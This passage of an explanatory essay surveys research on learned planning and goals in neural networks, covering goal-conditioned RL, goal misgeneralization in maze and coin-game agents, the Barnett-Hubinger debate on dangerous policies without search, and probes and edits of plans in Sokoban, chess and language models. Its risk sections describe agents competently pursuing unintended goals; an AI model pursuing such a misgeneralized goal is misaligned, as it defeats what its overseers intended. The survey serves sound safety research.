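Here p(g | s, a) is the probability of finding the agent in state g at a random later time, with nearer times weighted more heavily. The denominator p(g) is the average of p(g | s, a) over all the states and actions in the records. The numerator is a rescaled successor representation, so these two networks also store long-run predictions that many tasks can share.

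The predictions describe how the agent behaved on average while pursuing many goals, not how it would behave if it were pursuing g. Training therefore alternates between learning the predictions, improving the policy and collecting new data. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that a version of the method converges, but the proof requires discarding some of the training examples.

### One decision

Suppose the robot is in room 12 and someone enters "library" as its goal. The goal network turns this into an embedding, say (2, 1). The other network computes an embedding for each of the four moves, and the dot products give the scores:

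| Move | Embedding | Score | Chance of reaching the library, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | (0.5, −1) | 0 | 1.0 |
| East | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.4 |
| South | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.7 |
| West | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.4 |

The robot drives east. If someone replaces the goal embedding with the one for the kitchen, say (−1, 1), west gets the highest score and the robot drives west. The goal embedding is therefore a represented objective, and the policy is retargetable.

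This version makes one round of comparisons over stored predictions, like generalized policy improvement, so it still counts as a planner of depth one. Eysenbach and colleagues remove this comparison by training a separate network to output actions with high scores, as in the humanoid controllers. The trained policy takes in the state and goal and outputs an action without comparing actions or plans.

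New goals need no extra weights, because the network computes their embeddings when it receives them. But some embeddings contain a lot of information about the environment. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) describes each goal by how many steps away it is from every state. In the small maze, this description is the same 700-bit list of distances as a perfect heuristic for that goal. A complete list is impossible in continuous environments, so agents use a learned approximation, as *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) explains.

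### Networks with up to 1,024 layers

Most reinforcement-learning networks have between two and five layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained much deeper ones with a contrastive method that uses the distance between embeddings instead of their dot product. The agents received no demonstrations or hand-designed rewards. Their scores are the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that they spent near the goal:

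| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, easy pushing task | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged "ant", large maze | 61 | 441 |
| Ant, maze that starts with a detour | 11 | 286 |
| Humanoid | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |

Performance often jumped at a particular depth. With four-layer networks, the humanoid fell over or threw itself toward the target, while with 16 layers it walked there upright. With 256 layers, it learned to vault over the wall in the U-shaped maze. Scores in that maze kept improving up to 1,024 layers, although the policy network had only 512 because training became unstable.

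In the ant maze with a detour, the ant has to begin by moving away from the goal. Much like the robot that drives toward stored coordinates, the four-layer network gave high scores to positions that were close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between. The 64-layer network's scores followed the corridors, which suggests that it had learned something about the layout.

Deeper networks were also better at stitching, or combining parts of separate experiences into a new route. Wang and colleagues trained ants only on start-goal pairs up to three units apart, then tested them on longer trips around a U-shaped wall. Networks with four layers reached only the nearest goal, four units away, while networks with 64 layers sometimes reached the farthest one.

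These gains came from agents that collected their own data. When agents learned from fixed recordings, going from four to 64 layers sharply lowered performance in two of three environments. Other recent results with recorded data are mixed too:

- On a simulated manipulation task in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), contrastive learning succeeded 19 percent of the time, goal-conditioned Q-learning 51 percent and the paper's own method 60 percent.
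- In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026), a policy that imitated recorded behavior did moderately well in small mazes but struggled in large ones. Adding training goals generated by a predictive model improved its stitching. The policy thus benefited from a world model during training without planning at decision time.

Extra layers also give a network more sequential steps, which it could use for search. The scores alone can't show whether the deepest networks learned to search.

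### Goals that training produces

Someone who supplies a goal can read it and change it. A network trained on a single reward has no goal input, and it may learn the wrong target, like the maze agent that could learn to reach either doors or red things. A supplied goal can be ambiguous in the same way. For example, if the library was the only room with a blue door during training, the network could learn to treat "go to the library" as "go to the blue door".

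*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) presented the first experimental demonstrations of agents that keep their skills in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal. The agents were feedforward networks that played simple video games with randomly generated levels.

| Training | Test | Typical behavior in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a coin, always at the right end of the level | Coin in a random place | Runs to the right end and ignores the coin |
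| Reach cheese, always in the maze's top-right corner | Cheese in a random place | Goes to the top-right corner |
| Reach a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Goes to the gem (89% of 102 trials) |
| Open chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collects all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behavior. The agent must earn little of the intended reward, and its actions must look more like the pursuit of some other reward than like the output of a policy with no goal. An agent can meet both conditions whether or not it searches.

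More varied training reduces this failure. Placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of training levels reduced it greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training accepts any policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible. If at most 1 percent of training mazes have the cheese away from the corner, training can accept a policy that always goes to the corner, because it loses at most 1 point in each of those mazes, or 0.01 averaged over all mazes. This argument doesn't depend on how the policy chooses its actions.

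One remedy is to let an adversary choose the training mazes in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary chooses mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. With ideal training, this guarantees a nearly optimal policy under any mixture of the available mazes. Practical versions reduced goal misgeneralization in experiments but did not always prevent it.

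Wrong goals can also be consistent. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colors in random mazes, then had them choose between objects in 276 different pairs. They gave each object a score for each agent and used the scores to predict held-out choices. The predictions identified the more frequent choice 89.7 percent of the time, although nothing in training had required consistent preferences. Agents trained on one target and then another often kept some attraction to features of the first. Shape usually mattered more than color, unlike in Langosco and colleagues' test with the yellow gem.

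### Editing the target inside a maze network

These experiments infer goals from behavior, but researchers can also look for them inside the network. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes on a language model navigating a grid and recovered a coarse map with approximate positions for the agent and its goal. Editing such information and watching where the agent goes is a stronger test because it shows whether the policy uses the information.

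In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran such a test on one of Langosco and colleagues' networks, which has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. During training, the cheese was somewhere in the five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent still reached it in 71 percent of about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner diverged. Three distances, including the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, predicted the agent's choice with 82 percent accuracy. The network seems to pursue the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others.

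The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 that tracked the cheese. They then replaced the values in those 11 with values from other mazes. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place.

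They then removed the cheese and raised one of 32,768 numbers, at the position in one channel that matched a chosen square. The agent often went toward that square. To measure the effect, they calculated the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities for the moves along the direct route to each target. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

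These figures are averages per move, not the share of runs that reached the target. If every move had a probability of 0.647, the agent would complete a 20-move route without deviating about once in 6,000 runs, although it could still arrive after a detour. Control was weaker in larger mazes and for targets far from the route to the top-right corner. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese.

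The edits also may not have changed the network's goal. The network may still have been attracted to cheese but responded as though the cheese were in a different place. Subtracting the cheese's effect on the activations often had the same result as hiding the cheese, which supports this reading. The edited number is still a represented objective in the sense used here, because it stands for a target location and changing it changes where the agent goes. But the experiment doesn't show that editing one variable could make the network seek a different kind of object.

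### Whether a goal is dangerous without search

Hubinger and colleagues require an optimizer to search, so a policy with only a represented objective falls outside their definition. In *malign generalization without internal search*, Matthew Barnett argues that such a policy could still be dangerous. Barnett imagines a spacecraft trained to land on pads that are always red. Its policy is a list of rules for firing the thrusters one way if red ground is to the left and the other way if it is to the right. If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, the craft will fly skillfully to the crater without comparing any plans.

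Barnett thinks this design could scale up if the rules called on complex subroutines, such as one for computing the fastest route to Paris. Evan Hubinger replied that such an agent is still an optimizer, with an objective that depends on the situation. Barnett objected that anyone can invent an objective to fit any agent, so calling it an optimizer explains little. Hubinger accepted that simple agents can show the spacecraft's kind of failure, but he expected that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk would need optimization, though he was "pretty uncertain about that".

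On both views, a policy can skillfully pursue the wrong target when only the target changes, as with the coin. They differ more about unfamiliar environments. If Hubinger is right, a policy without search should become less competent as its environment becomes less like those in training, until it is incompetent, so a wrong goal would do limited damage. If Barnett is right, broad enough training could keep the policy competent, and it could pursue the wrong goal in environments it had never seen.

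The most direct evidence on competence supports Hubinger's view. It comes from *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which compares a planner that uses a learned world model with five methods that train policies to act without planning. In one experiment, all the agents learned from recordings of random movement in 5, 10, 20 or 40 maze layouts, then had to reach goals in new layouts. With five training layouts, only the planner generalized well. The other methods did worse the more a test maze differed from the training mazes, even though every method could reach 100 percent success in a single fixed maze.

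The planner was weaker in a simpler environment with two rooms joined by a door. The table gives success rates for reaching a goal in the other room:

| Method | Good recordings | Recordings that never cross the doorway |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with a learned world model | 80% | 34% |
| HILP, no planner | 100% | 100% |
| Goal-conditioned Q-learning, no planner | 94% | 22% |
| Contrastive learning, no planner | 89% | 15% |

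HILP learns a representation in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them, along with a policy that can move in any direction in it. HILP could therefore connect the two rooms without search, even though no recording connected them. The planner did better than HILP when the task changed from reaching a point to avoiding a pursuer, but the planner also took about 100 times as long to run as the methods without planning.

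Langosco and colleagues' maze agents are evidence for Barnett's view. They had no built-in planner, but they trained on 100,000 mazes and could find their way through new ones, sometimes to the wrong target. Brown and Young's agents did the same after training with a new maze in every episode. Perhaps varied training can make up for the lack of a planner, and five layouts were too few. The studies also differ in that Sobal and colleagues' agents learned from recordings of random movement, while the others learned from their own attempts.

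However, a network without a built-in planner might still learn to search. If the maze agents learned to search, their competence would fit Hubinger's view just as well. Their task may also be too easy to settle the question, because the mazes have no loops, so only one direct route leads to each target. A better test would use networks that researchers had examined for signs of search, train them on thousands of layouts with loops, and then change both the target and the kind of layout.

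## Planning found inside networks trained without a planner

A network can learn to plan without being given a planner. The clearest cases come from chess and the puzzle game Sokoban, where researchers have found plans inside trained networks and changed them. These networks also show what a learned planner looks like, which bears on whether several tasks could share one.

### A Sokoban network that benefits from waiting

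In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, and one careless move can make a level unsolvable. For *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a ten-by-ten board. Training was model-free, meaning the network learned from rewards and was not given a world model or a search routine.

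The network, called DRC, keeps a grid of numbers that matches the board. Each of its three layers has 32 numbers, called channels, for every square and updates each square from the squares around it. The three layers run three times before every move, so the network does nine rounds of computation per move with three sets of weights. It carries the results over to the next move.

DRC solved 99 percent of test levels after a billion training steps. A large feedforward network solved 96 percent, and an agent that simulates possible futures with a learned model solved 84 percent.

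Guez and colleagues define planning by behavior. They expect a planner to handle new situations, learn from little data and make good use of extra thinking time. They tested the last by making trained networks do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This improved DRC's results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 percent but didn't help a simpler recurrent network.

We would expect this behavior from a planner, but it has other possible explanations. DRC's layers pass detailed information only one square at a time, so the network may need several rounds to combine information from opposite ends of the board. Heuristics that depend on the whole board would also benefit from extra rounds, even if they never compared two routes.

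### Reading the plan

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looks for evidence of planning inside a DRC network. By its definition, a planner must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

The researchers guessed that the network would store two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next enter it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values, which are the four directions and "never". They trained linear probes to read these values from a layer's 32 numbers for the square. Each probe has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to work out a plan by itself. These probes did far better than probes given the board instead of the layer's numbers. Adding the numbers for the eight surrounding squares hardly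 improved the results, which suggests that the network stores each part of its plan at the square it concerns.

The decoded values, when drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop during the first moves of a level. Some grew forward from a box, others backward from a target, and several grew at the same time. In one level, the network first planned an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

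They compare this to a parallel bidirectional search, which works from both the start and the goal until the two halves meet. This can greatly reduce the number of sequences to consider. The office robot's forward search considered over a million sequences to look ten moves ahead, while two searches of five moves each would consider 2,048 in total.

The plans also improved while the agent waited. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers. With each run, the plans that the probes decoded tended to match the agent's later behavior more closely. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the same point as the stored plans appeared. Both results support the idea that the network uses the extra time to plan.

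In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found plans that reach much further ahead. On hard levels, their probe correctly predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps in advance.

The agent also appears to have learned to walk in circles to gain time for planning. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Its stored plans were less accurate when these loops began, scoring 51 out of 100 against 68 at comparable moments, and they improved faster during the loops. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early loops.

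### Changing the plan

To check that the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route to the same place. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and pointed the agent or box toward the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route.

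| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random edit | Box's route | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits of similar size sometimes worked too, so part of the effect may come from just disrupting the short route. The difference from random edits is still large, especially in the third layer.

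These 200 levels of each type were handmade and fairly simple, but Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests on standard hard levels in 2024. Editing a planned box push changed the agent's action as intended in 49 percent of cases. The figure rose to 82.5 percent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted success in any one. Edits to the agent's own planned steps worked only 7 and 21 percent of the time by these two measures. The plan for the boxes seems to control most of what the agent does.

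### How the network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the algorithm in the network's weights. Of the 96 channels in the network's three layers, 59 store parts of routes. If a box should move down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel is active at the first two squares of the route and a "right" channel at the next two. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others later ones, so the network can store plans to push two boxes through the same square in different directions at different times.

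The network builds these routes with kernels, which are small grids of weights that it applies at every square:

1. One set of kernels activates path channels next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Other kernels extend each route by a square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. The kernels for going straight are stronger than the kernels for turning, so a route usually turns only when something blocks it.
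3. Walls produce negative values. The kernels that extend routes also spread these values back along a blocked route, which weakens it until another route can take over.
4. Where routes leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the others and the strongest wins.

Several tests support this account. Clearing the path channels' memory of earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Taufeeque and colleagues also turned negative values next to a weakening route into positive ones, which stopped the weakening in 85 percent of cases in the long-term channels and 49 percent in the short-term channels. In one level, the network planned a route through a wall after this change. When they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed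 active.

Four more DRC networks, trained from different random starting weights, had the same main parts. The pattern of mutual suppression appeared within the first 1 percent of training. The account is still incomplete. For example, it doesn't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another.

### Whether the network searches

Researchers have disagreed about whether this process is search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that DRC doesn't generate several plans, evaluate them and select the best. They couldn't find a stored value for each plan, and the benefit from thinking time was unrelated to how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

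The later work on path channels weakens this conclusion because it shows that partial routes compete and that a mechanism selects between them. DRC therefore contains a planner by the definition used here, although it evaluates routes crudely. Shorter routes usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the network doesn't seem to store their length. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by starting the network with two unfinished routes in memory, one 13 moves long and the other seven. Both needed two more squares to reach the target, and the network chose the 13-move route.

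They argue that DRC is a mesa-optimizer with an internal objective that differs harmlessly from its reward. It is less clear whether DRC meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective. Several channels mark the targets, which change with every level. But the preference for short routes is spread across the kernels, so nobody could make the network prefer long routes by editing a single number.

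### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone, which chooses a move in one pass through 15 layers. The network was trained to imitate the results of Leela's tree search, so it had more help than DRC in learning to plan, but no part of it was designed to search.

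Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve and a weaker one couldn't. The network processes the 64 squares separately, as a language model processes words, so the researchers could look for information about future moves at particular squares. They made a small change to each position, such as adding a piece, then copied the network's activations for one square from the changed position into the original.

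Copying the square where the player's second move would land (chess researchers call this the third move, counting the opponent's reply) had an unusually large effect. In the tenth layer, it lowered the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 percent. Copying most other squares had much less effect.

They also found that one attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Removing this connection had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. A simple probe identified the third move with 92 percent accuracy.

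This is good evidence of look-ahead along one line of play, at least in difficult puzzles. Search would also require the network to compare different lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) provides some evidence that the network compares lines, and finds that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The mechanisms are similar at different distances, but how far ahead the network looks depends heavily on the position.

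Later work shows that the network doesn't always play the move its look-ahead favors. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's output layer to its intermediate results to see which move it would choose if it stopped early. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead mechanism still worked in these puzzles, and the same attention connection still mattered.

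Most of the correct moves involved sacrificing a piece, and the network usually chose quieter moves instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its later layers favored safe play too strongly. They adjusted one of these layers to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had got wrong. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 that it had previously got wrong and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

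The training objective doesn't explain these mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's tree search on the same positions, an average of 93 percent of the search effort went to the correct move, so training on those positions would have rewarded that move. The network had probably learned a caution that is useful in ordinary games. This matters for the argument about risk because finding search inside a network isn't enough to show that search controls its behavior.

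The look-ahead found in Leela's network also complicates claims about chess "without search". The transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's ratings has no external search routine, but it could also look ahead internally.

### Larger boards and more boxes

Each of these networks learned a single game, so they can't show whether different games would share a planner. The Sokoban networks do reuse their planner within the game, applying the same kernels at every square, for every box and in every level. The layout and targets are inputs, so the planner also works for new targets with the same weights. Much of this sharing comes from the design, because a convolutional network has to use the same kernels across the whole board.

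Tests on unfamiliar levels show how general the planner is. Guez and colleagues' DRC network performed only 3.5 percent worse with seven boxes than with four. A smaller version performed 18.5 percent worse, and in earlier work the agent that simulates futures performed 34 percent worse.

Larger boards were harder. DRC's final layers accept only a ten-by-ten board, so in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced them with simple probes that read the next move from the path information. They then tested the network on a collection of human-designed levels:

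| Board size | Levels solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within ten by ten | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| Larger in one dimension | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Larger in both dimensions | 64 of 484 | 13% |

Larger levels may be harder for other reasons, and the probes agreed with the original layers on only 78 percent of moves. A test with simple zigzag corridors is easier to interpret. The network solved corridors up to 15 by 15 and failed on larger ones, however long it waited.

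The 2025 study found that this happened because activations fade as a route grows, and training on small boards had made the kernels only strong enough for short routes. Multiplying the weights that update the network's memory by 1.2 let it solve zigzags up to 25 by 25. A similar adjustment solved a level on a 40-by-40 board that the original network had failed to solve, but making the weights too strong made the plans chaotic. The method of extending routes was therefore more general than the trained weights.

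### New rules

Changing the rules of Sokoban would be a much harder test. A kernel that extends a "right" route by one square also encodes that a box pushed right moves one square to the right, so the same weights contain part of the world model and carry out a step of the search. Someone could replace the office robot's floor plan and keep its search routine, but there is no obvious way to replace DRC's rules for pushing boxes without also replacing much of its planner.

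The chess network may separate its world model from its planner a little more. Jenner and colleagues found that 78 of its 360 attention heads follow the legal moves of knights, bishops or rooks. A different head carries information back from a future move. But how these parts work together may still be specific to chess.

Guez and colleagues also trained DRC on other tasks, including a game with locked boxes and a simplified Pac-Man, and it did well. They trained a separate network for each task, so the results show that one architecture can learn several games but don't show that one planner can serve them all. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in the Pac-Man network too.

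A direct test would be to train one network on two games that use the same kind of board but different rules. Researchers could then damage the parts that extend and compare routes in one game and see whether play got worse in the other. They would also have to check that the damage hadn't removed knowledge of the board that both games need.

### A graph network with several algorithms

*MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) studied sharing more directly, in networks that process graphs. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links. One network learned the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds the shortest distance from a starting node to each of the others. At each step, the algorithm sets every node's distance to the smallest sum of a neighbor's current distance and the length of the link between them.

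For example, suppose node A is four units from the start by a direct link, and node B is one unit from the start and two from A. After one step, A's distance is four and B's is one. After the second step, A's distance drops to three because the route through B is shorter.

Training included a penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushes unnecessary ones toward zero. This is closer to pressure for a short description than anything in the Sokoban experiments. Ten of the network's 18,240 connections were enough to reproduce its performance. A larger set of connections already worked early in training, and the penalty then gradually removed the unnecessary ones.

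He and colleagues trained another network to do a second task as well: deciding whether a node can be reached from the start at all. The standard method is breadth-first search, which spreads outward from the start one link at a time. The network could have learned this as a separate procedure. Instead, it took the internal value it had computed for the shortest distance, x, and calculated

$$-0.2927x + 2.6463$$

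It counts the node as reachable if the result is positive, which happens when x is below about 9. Eleven connections were enough for both tasks, one more than the first network needed for shortest distances alone.

This is a clear case of sharing in a network under pressure to be small. But the second task uses the result of the first task's computation and does no search of its own, much as several tasks can use the same successor features. The shortcut also seems to rely on the lengths of the routes in the graphs. A reachable node at the end of a very long route might be above the cutoff, although the network made no such mistakes in a large test set.

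A third network learned seven graph algorithms, each with its own input and output layers but all using the same central network. For each algorithm, He and colleagues looked for the most important connections, keeping less than 1 percent of the total. Three algorithms that depend on the lengths of links used many of the same connections. So did depth-first search, which follows one path as far as possible before trying another, and two tasks whose standard solutions rely on it.

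Tasks that share connections don't necessarily share a working algorithm. In tests, the network scored 97 percent and 88 percent on the two related tasks but only 36 percent on depth-first search, so it probably wasn't solving those two tasks by running a correct depth-first search.

These experiments also can't show whether compression favors a shared world model over a shared planner. The network receives each graph as input, so it has no map to store and can share only its procedures and their results across tasks. A fairer comparison would use tasks on one large, fixed graph that the network had to remember.

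### Conditions that accompany learned search

Recurrence seems to help. It lets a network repeat a computation without adding parameters, and it lets DRC continue a plan from one move to the next. But Guez and colleagues found that one layer run nine times did worse than three layers run three times. Nine different layers run once each eventually did even better on medium-difficulty levels, solving 94 percent against 91.5 percent for the three-layer network. That version still had a memory between moves. Leela's network, however, has no recurrence, and Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a feedforward Sokoban network.

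The network's layout also matters. A recurrent network without a grid-shaped memory solved only 74 percent of Sokoban levels. DRC's grid makes it easy to store a plan at the squares where it applies and extend it to neighboring squares, which is a large advantage in a game about moving things around a board.

The tasks tend to punish mistakes. In Sokoban, an early push can ruin a level many moves later, and in the chess puzzles only one move wins. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that, in levels DRC solved only with extra thinking time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without that time. An agent has less reason to plan in a task where it can correct its mistakes.

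Training also included many different positions, which makes solutions hard to memorize. When Guez and colleagues used only 10,000 levels instead of 900,000, the larger DRC network still did nearly as well on new levels as on familiar ones, with a gap of 6.5 percentage points. The gap was 33.5 points for the smaller version, which had about 300,000 fewer parameters and did a third of the computation. In this case, a network seems to have needed enough parameters and computation to learn a good planner at all. If compression alone led networks to general methods, we might expect the smaller one to generalize better.

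It is hard to say which of these conditions are necessary, because no experiment has varied them all separately and then checked inside each network for search. Comparisons between architectures mostly measure performance, and the detailed studies of plans cover only a few successful networks. The maze agents that sometimes went to the wrong target also had varied levels, but their mazes had no loops and wrong turns could be undone, so they had less need to search than a Sokoban player.

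## Whether language models share one search procedure across tasks

A large language model uses the same weights to write poems, answer history questions and repair software, so it has far more opportunity to share a planner than a network that only plays Sokoban. It could search within a single forward pass, which produces one token (a word or part of a word), or across many passes through written reasoning.

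### Plans for a word that comes later

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model plans within a forward pass only if its internal representation of a future word causes it to write that word and also shapes the words in between so that the future word fits. Reading the future word from the activations isn't enough, because a probe could also predict the next numbers from a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which takes no planning.

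In their simplest test, the model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an", only because "accountant" comes after it. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it. They also found features (directions in the activations that stand for single concepts) for "accountant" that were active before the model wrote the article. Switching these features off made "an" less likely, and strengthening them corrected many failures, even in mid-sized models.

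Writing a rhyming couplet requires a longer plan. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line that ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, and the model then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers injected a different end word in 25 poems, the model ended the line with that word 70 percent of the time and changed the rest of the line to fit. The two active candidates hint that the model compares possible endings, but the interventions only show that the planned word affects the rest of the line.

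Open models seem to plan couplets much less. Qwen-3 14B produced a correct rhyme about 60 percent of the time. Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, which switched the rhyme in about 40 percent of cases. But the new second line led up to the new rhyme no better than the original line did. The model apparently does little to plan the ending when it starts the second line, then retrieves the rhyme from the first line when the second is nearly over.

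Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested models of up to 70 billion parameters from three families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. They replaced these activations with those from a poem that had a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme up to 63 percent of the time in Gemma-3-27B and almost never in the other models, which still relied on the rhyme word itself. In Gemma, five attention heads move most of the information about the rhyme to the line break, but the experiment doesn't show that even this model compares possible endings. In ordinary text, probes for the word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

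Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn these abilities piecemeal. Choosing "an" and finding a rhyme use different circuits, and a model learns each one when the task is frequent and important enough to justify the capacity. As with the Sokoban networks, this fits poorly with the compression argument, because planning appeared one task at a time, and in the larger models rather than those with the least capacity.

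They also suggest that ordinary pretraining puts little pressure on models to plan. During pretraining, the model always receives the correct earlier words, so it never has to continue a sentence after choosing the wrong article. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output might create more pressure, because the model then has to continue from the words it generated.

### A shared format for intermediate results

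More recent models do share something across tasks within a forward pass. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) studies several Anthropic models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the vocabulary, its method finds a direction in the activations that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Researchers can then exchange two concepts by swapping the activations along their directions.

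The model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but its direction is active in the middle layers. Swapping that direction for the "ant" direction changes the answer to 6. In Sonnet 4.5, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time on 50 questions with a similar unstated step. When the model was writing a couplet, replacing the planned word "fight" with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the swap also affected the word before the rhyme.

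One direction can serve several operations. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. These operations share an input format, much as the office robot's trips share a slot for the destination. But looking up a capital and looking up a language are different operations, and neither compares candidates. The experiment is therefore evidence of shared information, but not of a shared search procedure.

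Like the locked-door test for a shared floor plan, the swaps also test for sharing, and by that test the sharing is incomplete. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" while it read a question about the passage. When asked for a famous author in that language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The continuation must have used another copy of the information or taken it directly from the passage.

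Removing the ten strongest of these directions at each position also affected some tasks much more than others. Removing them over a wide enough band of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero but barely changed scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the intermediate results were in the written text instead.

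Claude Opus 4.5 has no loop within a pass, so it worked through (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 across successive layers. The intermediate values 21 and 42 and the answer 49 reached the top of the readout, each in a later layer than the last.

### One world model or many partial ones

If language models shared a single coherent world model, they could use it for tasks unlike those in training. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with transformers trained only on directions for taxi trips in Manhattan, whose street map has 4,580 intersections. After training on shortest routes, a model gave a true shortest route for 97 percent of new trips, and a probe could usually read the current intersection from its activations.

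But the models often treated two sets of directions to the same corner differently, even though both should allow the same onward routes. The table gives the models' scores on this test, where a perfect map would score 1. It also gives the share of trips that remained valid when the researchers randomly replaced some of a model's turns with other legal ones.

| Routes in training | Same-corner score | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
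|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with varied traffic | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

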